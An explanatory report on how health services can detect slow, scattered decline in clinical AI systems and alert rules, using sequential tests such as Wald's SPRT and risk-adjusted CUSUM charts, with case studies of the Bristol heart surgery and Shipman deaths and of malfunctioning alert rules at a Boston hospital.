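# Detecting slow, scattered change in clinical AI systems across hospitals

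## What slow change in a clinical AI system is, and why it is hard to see

Clinical AI systems are programs that use patient data to predict, detect or describe something relevant to a patient's care. Their accuracy can change after installation because patients, medical practice, equipment and the programs themselves all change. Sometimes the change is gradual and affects only a few hospitals at a time, and the nurses and doctors who use the system every day may remark on it before any measurement shows it. The question is how a health service can catch such a change early, when staff at several hospitals have remarked on it but it is still too small to stand out at any one of them.

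The problem is older than AI. Statisticians developed many of the methods for detecting slow change while working on hospital death rates, medical devices and simple alert rules, and much of the evidence about how well the methods work still comes from those areas.

### The systems and the people who watch them

Staff work with four main kinds of system. A risk score estimates a patient's chance of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a return to hospital within 30 days. An image reader marks or measures findings on a scan. An alert rule shows staff a message (an alert) whenever a patient's record meets a fixed condition, such as a drug order that conflicts with a blood result. Many of these rules involve no AI. A note-writing tool records a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

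Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to a 2025 national survey. They estimate that 73% of hospitals used AI note-writing tools and 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. About 55% used AI to help interpret medical images, and 54% used it for clinical decision support, which includes alerts. Hospitals often get risk scores from the company that supplies their electronic health record, and 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from that company. Image-reading tools mostly come from other suppliers, as do many note-writing tools, since 85% of hospitals with generative AI had products from third-party developers.

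Oversight of clinical AI is often split within a hospital. Usually the radiology department oversees image readers, the informatics staff oversee alert rules, and note-writing tools are left to the clinician who has to read and sign each draft. For predictive AI, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 74% of hospitals held more than one body accountable for evaluation. A dedicated committee (66%) and department heads (60%) were the most common, and IT staff (41%) were the least. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, reported that the share of hospitals unable to say whose models they run was 1.0% in 2023 and 16.8% in 2024, though a jump of that size in one year may partly reflect how people answered the questionnaire.

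Even a hospital that finds a fault may be unable to fix it, because licences for proprietary models can forbid local recalibration or retraining (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*). The hospital can then report the fault to the model's owner or pause the tool.

### How change enters

Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs, in the link between inputs and outcomes, or in the system itself. Decay is drift that has made the system perform worse. Much drift is harmless, so monitoring that treats every change as a fault will waste the time of whoever investigates.

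In the usual notation, X stands for the inputs (age, blood results, the pixels of a scan) and y for the outcome that the system predicts. A model learns from their joint distribution, which has two factors:

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

The first factor, P(X), is how common each kind of patient is, and the second, P(y | X), is how likely the outcome is for a patient of that kind. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the consensus of a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. They call a change in P(X) covariate drift, a change in the overall outcome rate P(y) target drift, and a change in P(y | X) concept drift.

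The simplest cause of change is a change in the patients. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a model that estimates the risk of suicidal behaviour flagged about 19 patients for each true case in its first year. In February 2021 the figure jumped to around 136. The hospital had begun to run the model on a much broader group of patients. Davis and colleagues found that the figure was still about 22 among the original group.

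Practice can change while the local population stays the same. Many cancer screening programmes stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and when they reopened, the backlog included more advanced cancers. Vaccination then changed the link between signs and disease. Infection carried a lower risk of death for vaccinated patients, and an early COVID-19 model with no input for vaccination could not account for this.

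New equipment and codes tend to cause more abrupt changes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, where staff changed the text label on a series of MRI scans. A tool that maps nerve tracts from those scans relied on the old label, and the number of times it ran each week fell to zero. Switching to a new edition of the international list of diagnosis codes can also change which patients count as having a disease.

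A vendor can also update a product without the hospital changing anything. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the same radiology examination questions several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Language models' answers vary somewhat between runs even without an update, and a different answer may be a better one, so the figure is more evidence of instability than of decline.

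A change can also be novel, meaning that existing monitoring has no category for the pattern of patients or errors. At the start of 2020, a model from 2019 could classify a patient with COVID-19 only as a case of something else, such as pneumonia. A chart of pneumonia cases might have shown a rise, but nobody had a chart of COVID-19 cases.

These causes overlap. Vaccination lowered both the number of cases and the risk that each case carried, and Rotalinti and colleagues consider how much of a loss in performance each cause explains to be an unsolved problem. The speed of the drift is a clue to its cause. They suggest that abrupt drift appears within days or weeks, often after a new guideline or device, while gradual drift from something like an ageing population may take five to ten years.

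### Discrimination and calibration

Whether drift has become decay depends on which kind of accuracy one measures, discrimination or calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates.

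Suppose a model gives 800 patients a risk of 5% and another 200 a risk of 20%. It predicts 40 cases in each group, and in the first year 40 occur in each. Some years later treatment has improved, and only 20 occur in each. The model ranks patients almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.656 instead of 0.663. But its calibration is badly off, because the true risks are now 2.5% and 10%, half of what it predicts. A dashboard that tracked only the AUC would show almost no change. A nurse who receives an alert for each high-risk patient would find one true case in every ten alerts, down from one in five.

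The number of alerts can also change while the model remains accurate in both senses. If sicker patients start to arrive, more of them cross the threshold for an alert or a treatment, and the workload grows.

Poor calibration does not always mean the model is faulty, either. Davis and colleagues followed a second model at Vanderbilt, which predicts readmission, from January 2018 to March 2022. In the final year, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions seemed to be falling. A manager who uses the model as a benchmark could interpret that as better care, while a doctor who uses it to decide about a patient could conclude that the model overstates risk.

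### Why the data are slow to show it

Hospitals check a prediction against the true outcome, called the label, but labels arrive late or never. Nobody can check a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over, and if the patient goes to a different hospital, the first may not find out. The system can also alter its own labels. When an alert leads a doctor to treat early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks false in the record. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, warn that a model with steady performance can appear to fail for this reason. Watching for changes in the inputs and outputs avoids the wait for labels, but they say the relation between such changes and actual performance is highly unpredictable.

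A second obstacle is that each site (a hospital, clinic or screening centre using the system) has few cases. For example, if a system produces 50 alerts a month at each of 20 sites, and the share that are correct falls from 20% to 16%, one site goes from about 10 correct alerts a month to 8. Chance alone moves that count by nearly 3 (one standard deviation), so the drop can't be distinguished from chance. Across all 20 sites, the count falls from about 200 to 160, and chance variation is only about 13, so the drop is easy to detect.

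Pooling all 20 sites works only if the system has decayed at every one. If it has decayed at four, the pooled count falls by 8, which is again too small to distinguish from noise. With six months of data, the drop would still be about one and a half standard deviations across all 20 sites, but about three and a half across the four affected sites alone. It is hard to know which four to pool, so a few remarks from staff could help a great deal. Davis and colleagues describe how small organisations struggle to tell drift from noise, and suggest that hospitals might monitor together through the networks they already use to exchange records.

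Gradual change also distorts a baseline drawn from recent data. If the share of correct alerts falls by a quarter of a percentage point each month, and a hospital compares each month with the average of the previous three, the difference is never more than half a point. After 16 months the system has lost four points, but no comparison has looked unusual. A fixed baseline from the first year avoids this problem, but it becomes outdated, and comparisons with it will eventually flag harmless changes in the patients or the season.

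More frequent checking produces more false alarms. If nothing has changed, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run every month on independent data, has a 46% chance of raising at least one in a year. Running it at 20 sites would produce about 12 false alarms a year. Checking each patient group separately adds more, but without those checks an average can mask decline in a subgroup, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, the time from a real change to the warning, or signal. Sequential tests, which update with each new observation while controlling the error rate, are designed to manage this trade-off.

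### What staff notice and what a dashboard shows

A staff report, broadly, is anything frontline staff say about a system's behaviour, from a formal incident report to a remark typed into an alert box. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department, which runs 17 algorithms of its own, is a detailed example of how such reports and routine data fit together.

One of the 17 algorithms outlines arteries in the head and neck so that specialists can build three-dimensional images. It began to fail often, producing no output. The specialists noticed and filed tickets, because they then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 for correcting the algorithm's version. Cook and colleagues write that each case appeared unique and that the underlying pattern was hard to make out. At first, the dashboard didn't make the pattern any clearer. The monthly failure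 rate climbed through much of 2024, but the running average, which blends new months with older and better ones, stayed below 5%. Only the annual review, which compared the failures with the scanner settings, linked them to a new type of CT scanner, and then more exactly to the large images and thin slices it often produced. A monthly count split by scanner type might well have revealed this sooner.

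Staff also catch errors that don't appear in logs. If an algorithm runs to completion but outlines the wrong region, the software records a success, and a person has to look at the image to find the error. Users can also tell when a tool has stopped being useful even though its accuracy has not dropped.

When the system misses a patient, no nurse receives an alert. Nobody on a ward can see that a 5% risk has become 2.5%, or that a hospital two hundred miles away has the same complaint. Counts show these things, and they can quickly show when results are missing. Before Mayo increased its monitoring in 2024, the technical team often learned about missing results from radiologists. It now learns about many of them from a weekly email of run counts.

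Davis and colleagues think that users may identify a failing tool before performance monitors do, but Dolin and colleagues stress that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians detect a decline. Both could be right, since staff can notice a decline before the monitors do and still notice it long after it began. Neither paper measures how often either happens.

### How common monitoring is

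Dolin and colleagues repeat the widely cited figure that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. That figure dates from 2024 and covers plans for products, so it is weak evidence of what hospitals do.

Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 79% of US hospitals with predictive AI did some evaluation or monitoring after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% said they did not know. Roughly half of hospitals responded, each through one person, usually the chief information officer. Because the category combines evaluation with monitoring, a single check after launch could count. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate accuracy locally, and they tend to have the fewest cases to learn from.

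Published experience is much thinner than the survey suggests. Andersen and colleagues searched up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described specific monitoring methods, but only nine reported a method being tested or used clinically. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched up to February 2026 under narrower rules that admitted only peer-reviewed empirical work, and kept 18 of 628 records. A few of the 18 followed live systems, mostly in radiology and in high-income countries. They found no prospective trial.

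## Deaths at Bristol and in Harold Shipman's practice: how sequential tests work

Two British scandals of the 1990s did much to bring sequential tests into medicine. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery, and in Hyde, near Manchester, the general practitioner (GP) Harold Shipman murdered his patients. In both places, people who worked near the doctors had misgivings. Statisticians later calculated when a running count of deaths could have given a signal.

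### Heart surgery at Bristol

Stephen Bolsin started at Bristol as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He soon worried that open-heart operations on children took too long, and that the children spent longer on the heart-lung machine than he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London. A count of deaths would not have recorded either duration.

The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* (2001) describes what Bolsin did next. In autumn 1989 he went to the professor of anaesthesia, who advised him to keep a record. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, the general manager, that the death rate for open-heart surgery in children under one was among the highest in the country. The letter also discussed the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, and Roylance responded only to that part. Bolsin said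 that the president of the national anaesthetists' association told him at a meeting in 1991 to keep his head down. By 1992 two senior theatre nurses shared his concern. In July 1992 he and Andrew Black, a university anaesthetist, began to tabulate the results for 233 children, and they had their findings by early 1993. In his evidence, which appears in the inquiry's *Concerns 1993*, Bolsin said that the numbers were small but pointed to a possible difference from the national average.

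The unit already had its own figures. The table gives death rates after heart surgery in children under one, with the national register's figure that was available for comparison. The rows do not all cover exactly the same operations.

| Period | Bristol | UK register |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (for 1984–87) |
| 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
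| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (for 1990) |

The clinicians knew the yearly numbers were small, so they also pooled several years. By 1989 the pooled figures were consistently worse than the national average, although the 1990 results could have reassured anyone looking at one year at a time. James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, attributed the gap in 1989/90 to a few complex operations.

Nobody outside the unit had a duty to act on the figures. Norman Halliday was medical secretary of the national group that designated specialist centres such as Bristol. In 1986 a Welsh professor complained about the quality of the surgery, but Halliday felt unable to pursue it because the complaint came without evidence. In 1992 he received Bristol's death rates and did not pursue those either. He told the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry that figures in isolation were of no particular value, and that nobody had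 said there was a problem.

In January 1995 a child died in an operation that Bolsin had opposed at a meeting the evening before. The hospital then brought in outside reviewers. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report Summary* (2001) estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would be expected at a typical English unit. It described Bristol as "awash with data" but found no system, inside or outside the hospital, for monitoring the quality of the surgery.

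### Shipman's patients

Shipman's victims were mostly older women, many of whom died at home. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a GP at a neighbouring surgery, told the coroner that too many of his patients were dying. Her practice countersigned his cremation forms, so she could compare his deaths with its own. A local undertaker had also noticed the number of deaths. The police made brief enquiries and closed the case in April without checking whether Shipman had a criminal record, so they missed his record for forging prescriptions. The Shipman Inquiry's second report (2003) severely criticised that investigation, after which he killed three more patients. A victim's daughter realised that he had forged her mother's will, which led to his arrest in September.

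The inquiry eventually identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, according to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004). The paper also describes an audit in which Professor Richard Baker compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local GPs. For patients aged 65 and over who died at home or in the practice, Baker estimated 175 excess deaths among women and 49 among men by 1998. That was almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry confirmed a year later.

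The deaths at both places could have been counted. It is harder to say when someone watching the count grow, without hindsight, would have had good reason to act.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A conventional test is designed for a fixed number of patients and a single analysis, so it is poorly suited to repeated checks. Statisticians inspecting armaments in the Second World War had the same difficulty, and Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test to address it.

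The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the odds of death are as expected and that they have doubled. After each patient, the statistician calculates the probability of the outcome under each hypothesis and divides the second probability by the first. The logarithm of that ratio is the patient's score. The running total of these scores rises when outcomes fit the second hypothesis better and falls when they fit the first better.

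A patient with a 10% expected risk of death has odds of dying of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, which is a risk of 18.2%.

- If the patient dies, the score is ln(0.182/0.1) = ln(2/1.1) = +0.598.
- If the patient survives, it is ln(0.818/0.9) = ln(1/1.1) = −0.095.

A death therefore counts for about as much as six survivals. The total has to carry on until it crosses one of two boundaries. Lauritzen (2004), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, gives them to a very good approximation:

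upper boundary = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower boundary = ln(β/(1 − α))

α is the chance of declaring a doubling that has not happened, and β is the chance of missing one that has. If both are 1%, the boundaries are +4.6 and −4.6. The statistician concludes that the odds have doubled if the running total rises above the upper boundary, and that they have not if it falls below the lower one. While it is between the two, they wait for the next patient. Eight deaths in a row would be enough to cross the upper boundary.

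Of all sequential tests with error rates this low, this one needs the fewest patients on average to reach a decision. In this example it averages roughly 150 patients if the odds have doubled and 175 if they have not. A conventional test with the same error rates would need about 380 every time.

### Page's CUSUM

Wald's test suits a batch of shells, which needs no more checking once an inspector accepts it, but a hospital keeps treating patients after a test has cleared it. If the statistician keeps adding to the same total, earlier good results offset later bad ones. With the odds as expected, the average score is −0.026 per patient, so the total is about −5.2 after 200 patients. If the odds then double, the average score rises to +0.031, and the total takes about 170 more patients to return to zero.

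In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a simple remedy, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM. The total can never fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

The chart signals when the total reaches a threshold, h. In the example, one death raises the total from 0 to 0.598, and seven survivals bring it back to zero. The total can't fall below zero, so further survivals don't offset later deaths. If deaths come closer together, the total climbs from its current value.

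A CUSUM has no lower boundary at which monitoring stops and concludes that nothing has changed, so if it runs for long enough it will signal even when nothing has. Its designer therefore can't limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 1%. Instead, they choose a threshold that gives an acceptable average run length, which is the mean time before a false alarm if nothing changes.

### Adjusting for each patient's risk

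The example assumed that every patient had the same 10% risk, which is seldom true of surgery. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, let the score depend on the patient's own risk, p, as estimated before the operation. To test for odds R times as high as expected, the scores are:

death: ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

survival: ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

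With R = 2 and p = 0.1 these are the two scores in the worked example. Other risks give different ones:

| Expected risk of death | Score for a death | Score for a survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +0.67 | −0.02 |
| 10% | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| about 54% | +0.26 | −0.43 |

The death of a low-risk patient is strong evidence that something is wrong. The death of a very sick patient is much weaker evidence, and if such a patient survives, that is a good sign.

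Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998. Of the patients, 461 died within 30 days of surgery. They used the first two years of data to estimate how the risk of death depended on the Parsonnet score, a points system that covers age, diabetes, kidney function and similar factors. Then they ran the charts from 1994 as though they had been monitoring at the time.

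The trainee surgeons had a death rate of only 2.5%, and a chart without risk adjustment signalled in early 1995 that they were doing unusually well. The signal disappeared once the chart accounted for how sick the patients were, because the trainees had been given easy cases. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a worrying rise in deaths at the end of 1994, and that signal also disappeared with risk adjustment. Without the adjustment, the centre could have investigated a competent surgeon and told colleagues to copy the trainees.

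Risk adjustment is only as good as the risk estimates it uses. When a trainee had serious difficulty, a consultant took over and the case was recorded under the consultant's name. No patient score can correct for that. The Parsonnet score also leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of operating on the arteries. Steiner and colleagues defend the omission because both depend on judgement, and a surgeon who rated every patient as difficult would always appear to do better than expected.

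The risk model can also go out of date. Guan and colleagues cite a study of five machine-learning models for predicting risk in UK heart surgery, which found strong evidence that the models' performance declined between 2012 and 2019. If the model starts to predict too many deaths, a surgeon who is getting worse may still look average. Steiner and colleagues guard against this with a second chart, which tests whether the odds of death have halved. If that chart signals, they re-estimate the expected rate.

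### False alarms and delay

A common rule of thumb puts numbers on the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / mean gain per observation after the change

In the worked example, the gain is 0.031 per patient once the odds have doubled. The natural logarithm of an average run length of 1,000 patients is 6.9, so the delay is about 225 patients.

This rule is a first-order approximation, and here it overestimates the delay. It sets the threshold at 6.9, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 patients between false alarms but in this example would give tens of thousands. A fuller calculation puts the threshold needed for 1,000 nearer to 3, and the delay nearer to 80 patients. For the British heart centre, Steiner and colleagues set the threshold at 4.5, which gave a false alarm about every 9,600 patients, or once in nine years. They calculated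 a delay of 215 patients for doubled odds, whereas the rule would give more than 400.

The rule is more useful for showing that making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 75 patients. The choice of score also affects the delay. Some earlier charts added up observed deaths minus expected deaths. With the same false alarm rate, a CUSUM using those scores would have taken 485 patients to detect the doubling that Steiner and colleagues' version detected in 215.

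Even a good chart can be slow to detect a change at a small site. A hospital that treats ten such patients a month takes eight months to reach 80 patients, and in that time six or seven more people die than expected. The calculation also assumes that labels arrive promptly, as they usually do for deaths within 30 days of surgery. Systems without prompt labels need the kind of test that researchers tried in Toronto and Scotland.

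Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the odds of death rise by half, to a risk of 14.3%, while the chart is testing for a doubling. The average gain per patient falls from 0.031 to about 0.004, so the total barely climbs. At a risk of 13%, the average score is below zero, so the chart signals only when several deaths happen to fall close together, though still sooner than if nothing had changed. A designer can test for a smaller change instead, but the chart will then respond more slowly to a large one.

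Gradual change causes the same problem at first. If the risk rises steadily from 10% to 18.2% over two years, the average score stays negative for the first 11 months, so the total keeps returning to zero even though the hospital is already losing patients it should have saved. Steiner and colleagues also criticise an earlier method for heart surgery because it kept updating its baseline, so a slow decline could become part of that baseline.

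### When the tests would have signalled

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Kinsman and colleagues applied Wald's test retrospectively to both scandals. They used deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, and deaths among children under one who had heart surgery at Bristol between 1984 and 1995. They also included a team of adult heart surgeons in London who were not under suspicion.

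Yearly totals need a slightly different score from single patients. If O is the number of deaths and E the number expected, the score for a doubled death rate is:

O × ln 2 − E

Each death adds 0.69 to the total, and each expected death subtracts 1. The total rises only if deaths exceed 1.44 times the expected number.

At thresholds the researchers considered reasonable, the test would have signalled for Bristol once the 1991 national register was published. It would have signalled for Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. It gave no signal for the London surgeons. The 1985 signal holds even at a strict threshold, since the total for women in Baker's death certificate data passed 13.8 that year, which corresponds to error rates of one in a million.

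Bolsin took his worries to his professor in 1989, at least two years before the register could have produced a signal. In Hyde, the test might have produced a signal 13 years before Reynolds raised concerns, or only one year before. An 81-year-old woman whom Shipman killed in January 1986 was the 65th of his 260 confirmed and probable victims, so 64 people had died before the earliest theoretical signal.

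Spiegelhalter and Best stress that it was theoretical, because nobody had data on death rates by GP. A team at Imperial College London that included Best later linked such data for the Shipman Inquiry, but only from 1993 onwards. The later date is therefore closer to what a health service could have achieved.

The Imperial team also ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 GPs for 1993 to 1999, with a threshold of 3. Twelve signalled, and Shipman was one of them. The other 11 had a large share of their deaths in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. Even after adjustment for age, death rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs, and the records contained very little about how ill the patients were. An investigator in the 1990s would have had a list of 12 doctors and no obvious reason to start with Shipman. (Running so many charts at once creates further false alarms, a problem that English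 hospitals met later on a larger scale.)

Bristol had better data, though they still had serious flaws. Spiegelhalter (1999), in *An initial synthesis of statistical sources concerning the nature and outcomes*, compared six sources for the public inquiry. The sources agreed fairly well about Bristol, but none followed patients up systematically. National hospital records from before 1991 were too poor to use, and the surgical register relied on voluntary reports from surgeons. Spiegelhalter could adjust for age group, type of operation and period, but not for how sick each child was. He also warned that his analysis could not establish what people might reasonably have known at the time.

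Some of these weaknesses mattered little. When critics pointed to 48 operations with no recorded outcome, the statisticians assumed that all those children had survived. According to their reply to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, this would have added about 3.6 to the expected deaths, which is small compared with an excess of more than 30.

The choice of source makes a larger difference. Hospital records for 1991 to March 1995 show 62 deaths after open-heart surgery in children of all ages, where a typical centre would have had about 28. The formula for yearly totals gives these figures a score of about 15, far above the 4.6 needed for 1% error rates. The surgical register for 1988 to March 1995 shows 139 deaths against about 92 expected. This excess of 47 is larger than in the hospital records, but the score is only about 4.7 because the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.5,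 barely above the level at which the score starts to rise. The periods differ, so the scores do not directly compare the two sources, but they show that a test for a doubling can almost miss a proportionally smaller, longer-lasting excess.

The baseline matters even more. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry described the unit's record as a failure to progress, not necessarily a decline. Death rates fell elsewhere, but Bristol's did not follow. A chart that compared the unit with its own past, as Steiner and colleagues did for their centre, might never have signalled. A hospital that checks an AI system only against the system's first year could miss the same kind of failure.

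Spiegelhalter therefore compared Bristol with the other English centres. He left Bristol out of the baseline and estimated how a typical centre would have performed, allowing for the ordinary spread between centres. A simple national average would have given the largest centres the most weight and treated normal differences between hospitals as faults.

Bristol and Shipman were also chosen with hindsight, when both were already known to be bad, and a test that signals for both could still signal for many others. The London surgeons are a useful check, but they are only one team. Spiegelhalter's analysis found another centre whose excess deaths in children over one were similar to Bristol's. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* provides a broader check, applying Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. Over 83 hospital-years,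 the test gave six signals at three hospitals, while the state's reports had named five at two. This is reassuring about false alarms, although both methods were applied to the same deaths after the event.

A signal doesn't identify a cause. Steiner and colleagues want an independent clinician to examine the deaths that triggered it, since the fault may lie in the risk model, in care before or after the operation, or with the surgeon. At Bristol this examination would have had to test the explanation some clinicians were already giving, that their patients were sicker than those at other centres. The public inquiry's experts rejected that explanation, but not until 1999. They still found considerable evidence of poor results after excluding the two riskiest groups of operations.

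## Broken alerts in Boston hospitals: what staff reported and what they missed

Death rates take months to measure and require an estimate of each patient's risk. Simple alert rules, which involve no AI, are easier to monitor because the software logs every alert it shows and the count is available the same day. Even so, one such rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston kept failing for more than three years.

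### The amiodarone reminder

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often disturbs the thyroid. The hospital had a rule that reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced how the rule broke in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. In November 2009 the drug's internal code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, so it still looked for code 40.

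Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. Those who started after the change had the new code, but they weren't due a reminder for a year, so the fault had no visible effect in the first year. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of several vendors' products and happened to use this reminder as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

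To estimate how many reminders had gone missing, the researchers fitted a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the failure. In outline:

expected alerts per day = a + b × date + c × weekend

The term b accounts for the usual growth in alerts over time, and c for the much lower numbers at weekends (the weekend term is 1 on a Saturday or Sunday and 0 otherwise). The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the period of the failure. The system showed 23,519, so 9,774 were missing. One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so fewer than 9,774 patients went without a reminder.

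This model could not have served as a live monitor, because it used data from after the repair. A hospital watching at the time would have had to project the earlier trend forward. A rough calculation suggests that this might have revealed the loss by mid-2011, some 20 months before the demonstration. The expected volume was about 28 alerts a day, or 850 a month. If the first year was normal and the loss then grew steadily, it grew by about 3% of the expected volume each month. Chance alone gives a monthly count of 850 a standard deviation of about 29. Repeat alerts for the same patient make the real variation larger, so this calculation assumes twice that, or 7%. The shortfall would then have reached three standard deviations after about seven months of fading. A comparison with the average of the previous three months would probably never have shown the loss, because the gap would have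 stayed at around 6%.

The hospital could have detected the problem even sooner by counting new patients who matched the rule, instead of the alerts they would trigger a year later. From November 2009, the rule could not match any patient newly starting amiodarone, so that count would have dropped to zero.

### One silence and two surges

After this discovery the researchers graphed each of the hospital's 201 active alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. They noticed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, although Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The gap lasted 850 days, and about 208 alerts a day were lost, according to the model. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued as normal.

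The researchers had trouble finding out why. Analysts were supposed to log every change by hand, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and an automatic audit log was faulty. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes, which showed that someone had added two conditions, on the child's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The conditions always came out false, so the rule could never fire. The analyst may have meant to edit a different rule. Someone later removed the conditions, also without logging the change, and the reminder had been working again for well over a year when the researchers noticed the gap.

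The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. A software upgrade made reminders of all kinds appear for the wrong patients, and the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions, including a mammogram and a Pap smear. Many users reported this immediately. The fourth malfunction affected a rule that suggests drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who are not already taking one. After a server restart, an external drug-classification service listed no drugs in that class, so the alert appeared for every patient with the disease. Users began reporting it almost immediately, but the technical teams took nearly three weeks to find and fix the cause.

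| Alert | Cause | Difference from expected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | Changed drug code | 9,774 too few | 39 months |
| Lead test at age two | Stray conditions in the rule | 176,708 too few | 850 days |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days |
| Aspirin and similar drugs | Failure of an external service | 69,592 too many | 19 days |

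### Why missing alerts go unreported

A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder on a baby boy's record knows that something is wrong. A missing reminder is harder to notice, because the most likely explanation is that the patient doesn't need the test. The doctor would recognise the fault only if they already knew the patient was overdue, in which case they wouldn't need the reminder. Someone who sees many two-year-olds could still have noticed that lead reminders were missing across their patients. Perhaps somebody did, since the stray conditions were eventually removed, but the log doesn't record why.

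Wright and colleagues were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly didn't know about.

They also emailed a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical IT. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four reported finding malfunctions through user reports, 14 while using the system themselves, nine through ongoing testing and six through performance reports. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

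The sample was small and not meant to be representative, and the officers could report only the faults that someone had found. If staff tend to notice unwanted alerts, a survey of known faults will contain mostly unwanted alerts and make staff look like better detectors than they are. The low figure for performance reports may also mean that few hospitals produced them. The survey is good evidence that hospitals depended on their staff to find faults, but it can't show how many faults the staff missed.

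A later collection of nine faults shows the same pattern. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe rules that failed to distinguish between, for example, tablets and eye drops. User comments exposed three rules that were producing unwanted alerts. In one of the silent faults, a reminder to offer smokers treatment did not appear for those who used a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, because the rule did not distinguish the spray from varenicline tablets, which are a treatment for smoking. One of the researchers found this fault only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondering how the rule would handle it.

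Hospitals therefore need automatic checks for alerts and data that stop arriving. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, a case report from a heart intensive care unit that lost its central monitoring data, recommends automated warnings whenever the connection fails or data stop arriving. To check alert rules, a hospital can keep test patients who should always trigger a given alert, but it has to keep their records current. A test patient set up in 2008 with amiodarone under code 40 would have triggered the reminder throughout the failure, so the test would not have detected it.

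### Watching how often alerts fire

Software can do what the Boston researchers did by eye. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) compared six statistical methods in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*. One, a Poisson changepoint model, finds the date that best divides a series of counts into two periods with different average rates. According to a later review of the field in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, all six methods found the known malfunctions in four decision-support systems. This was a fairly easy test because the researchers already knew the faults were there.

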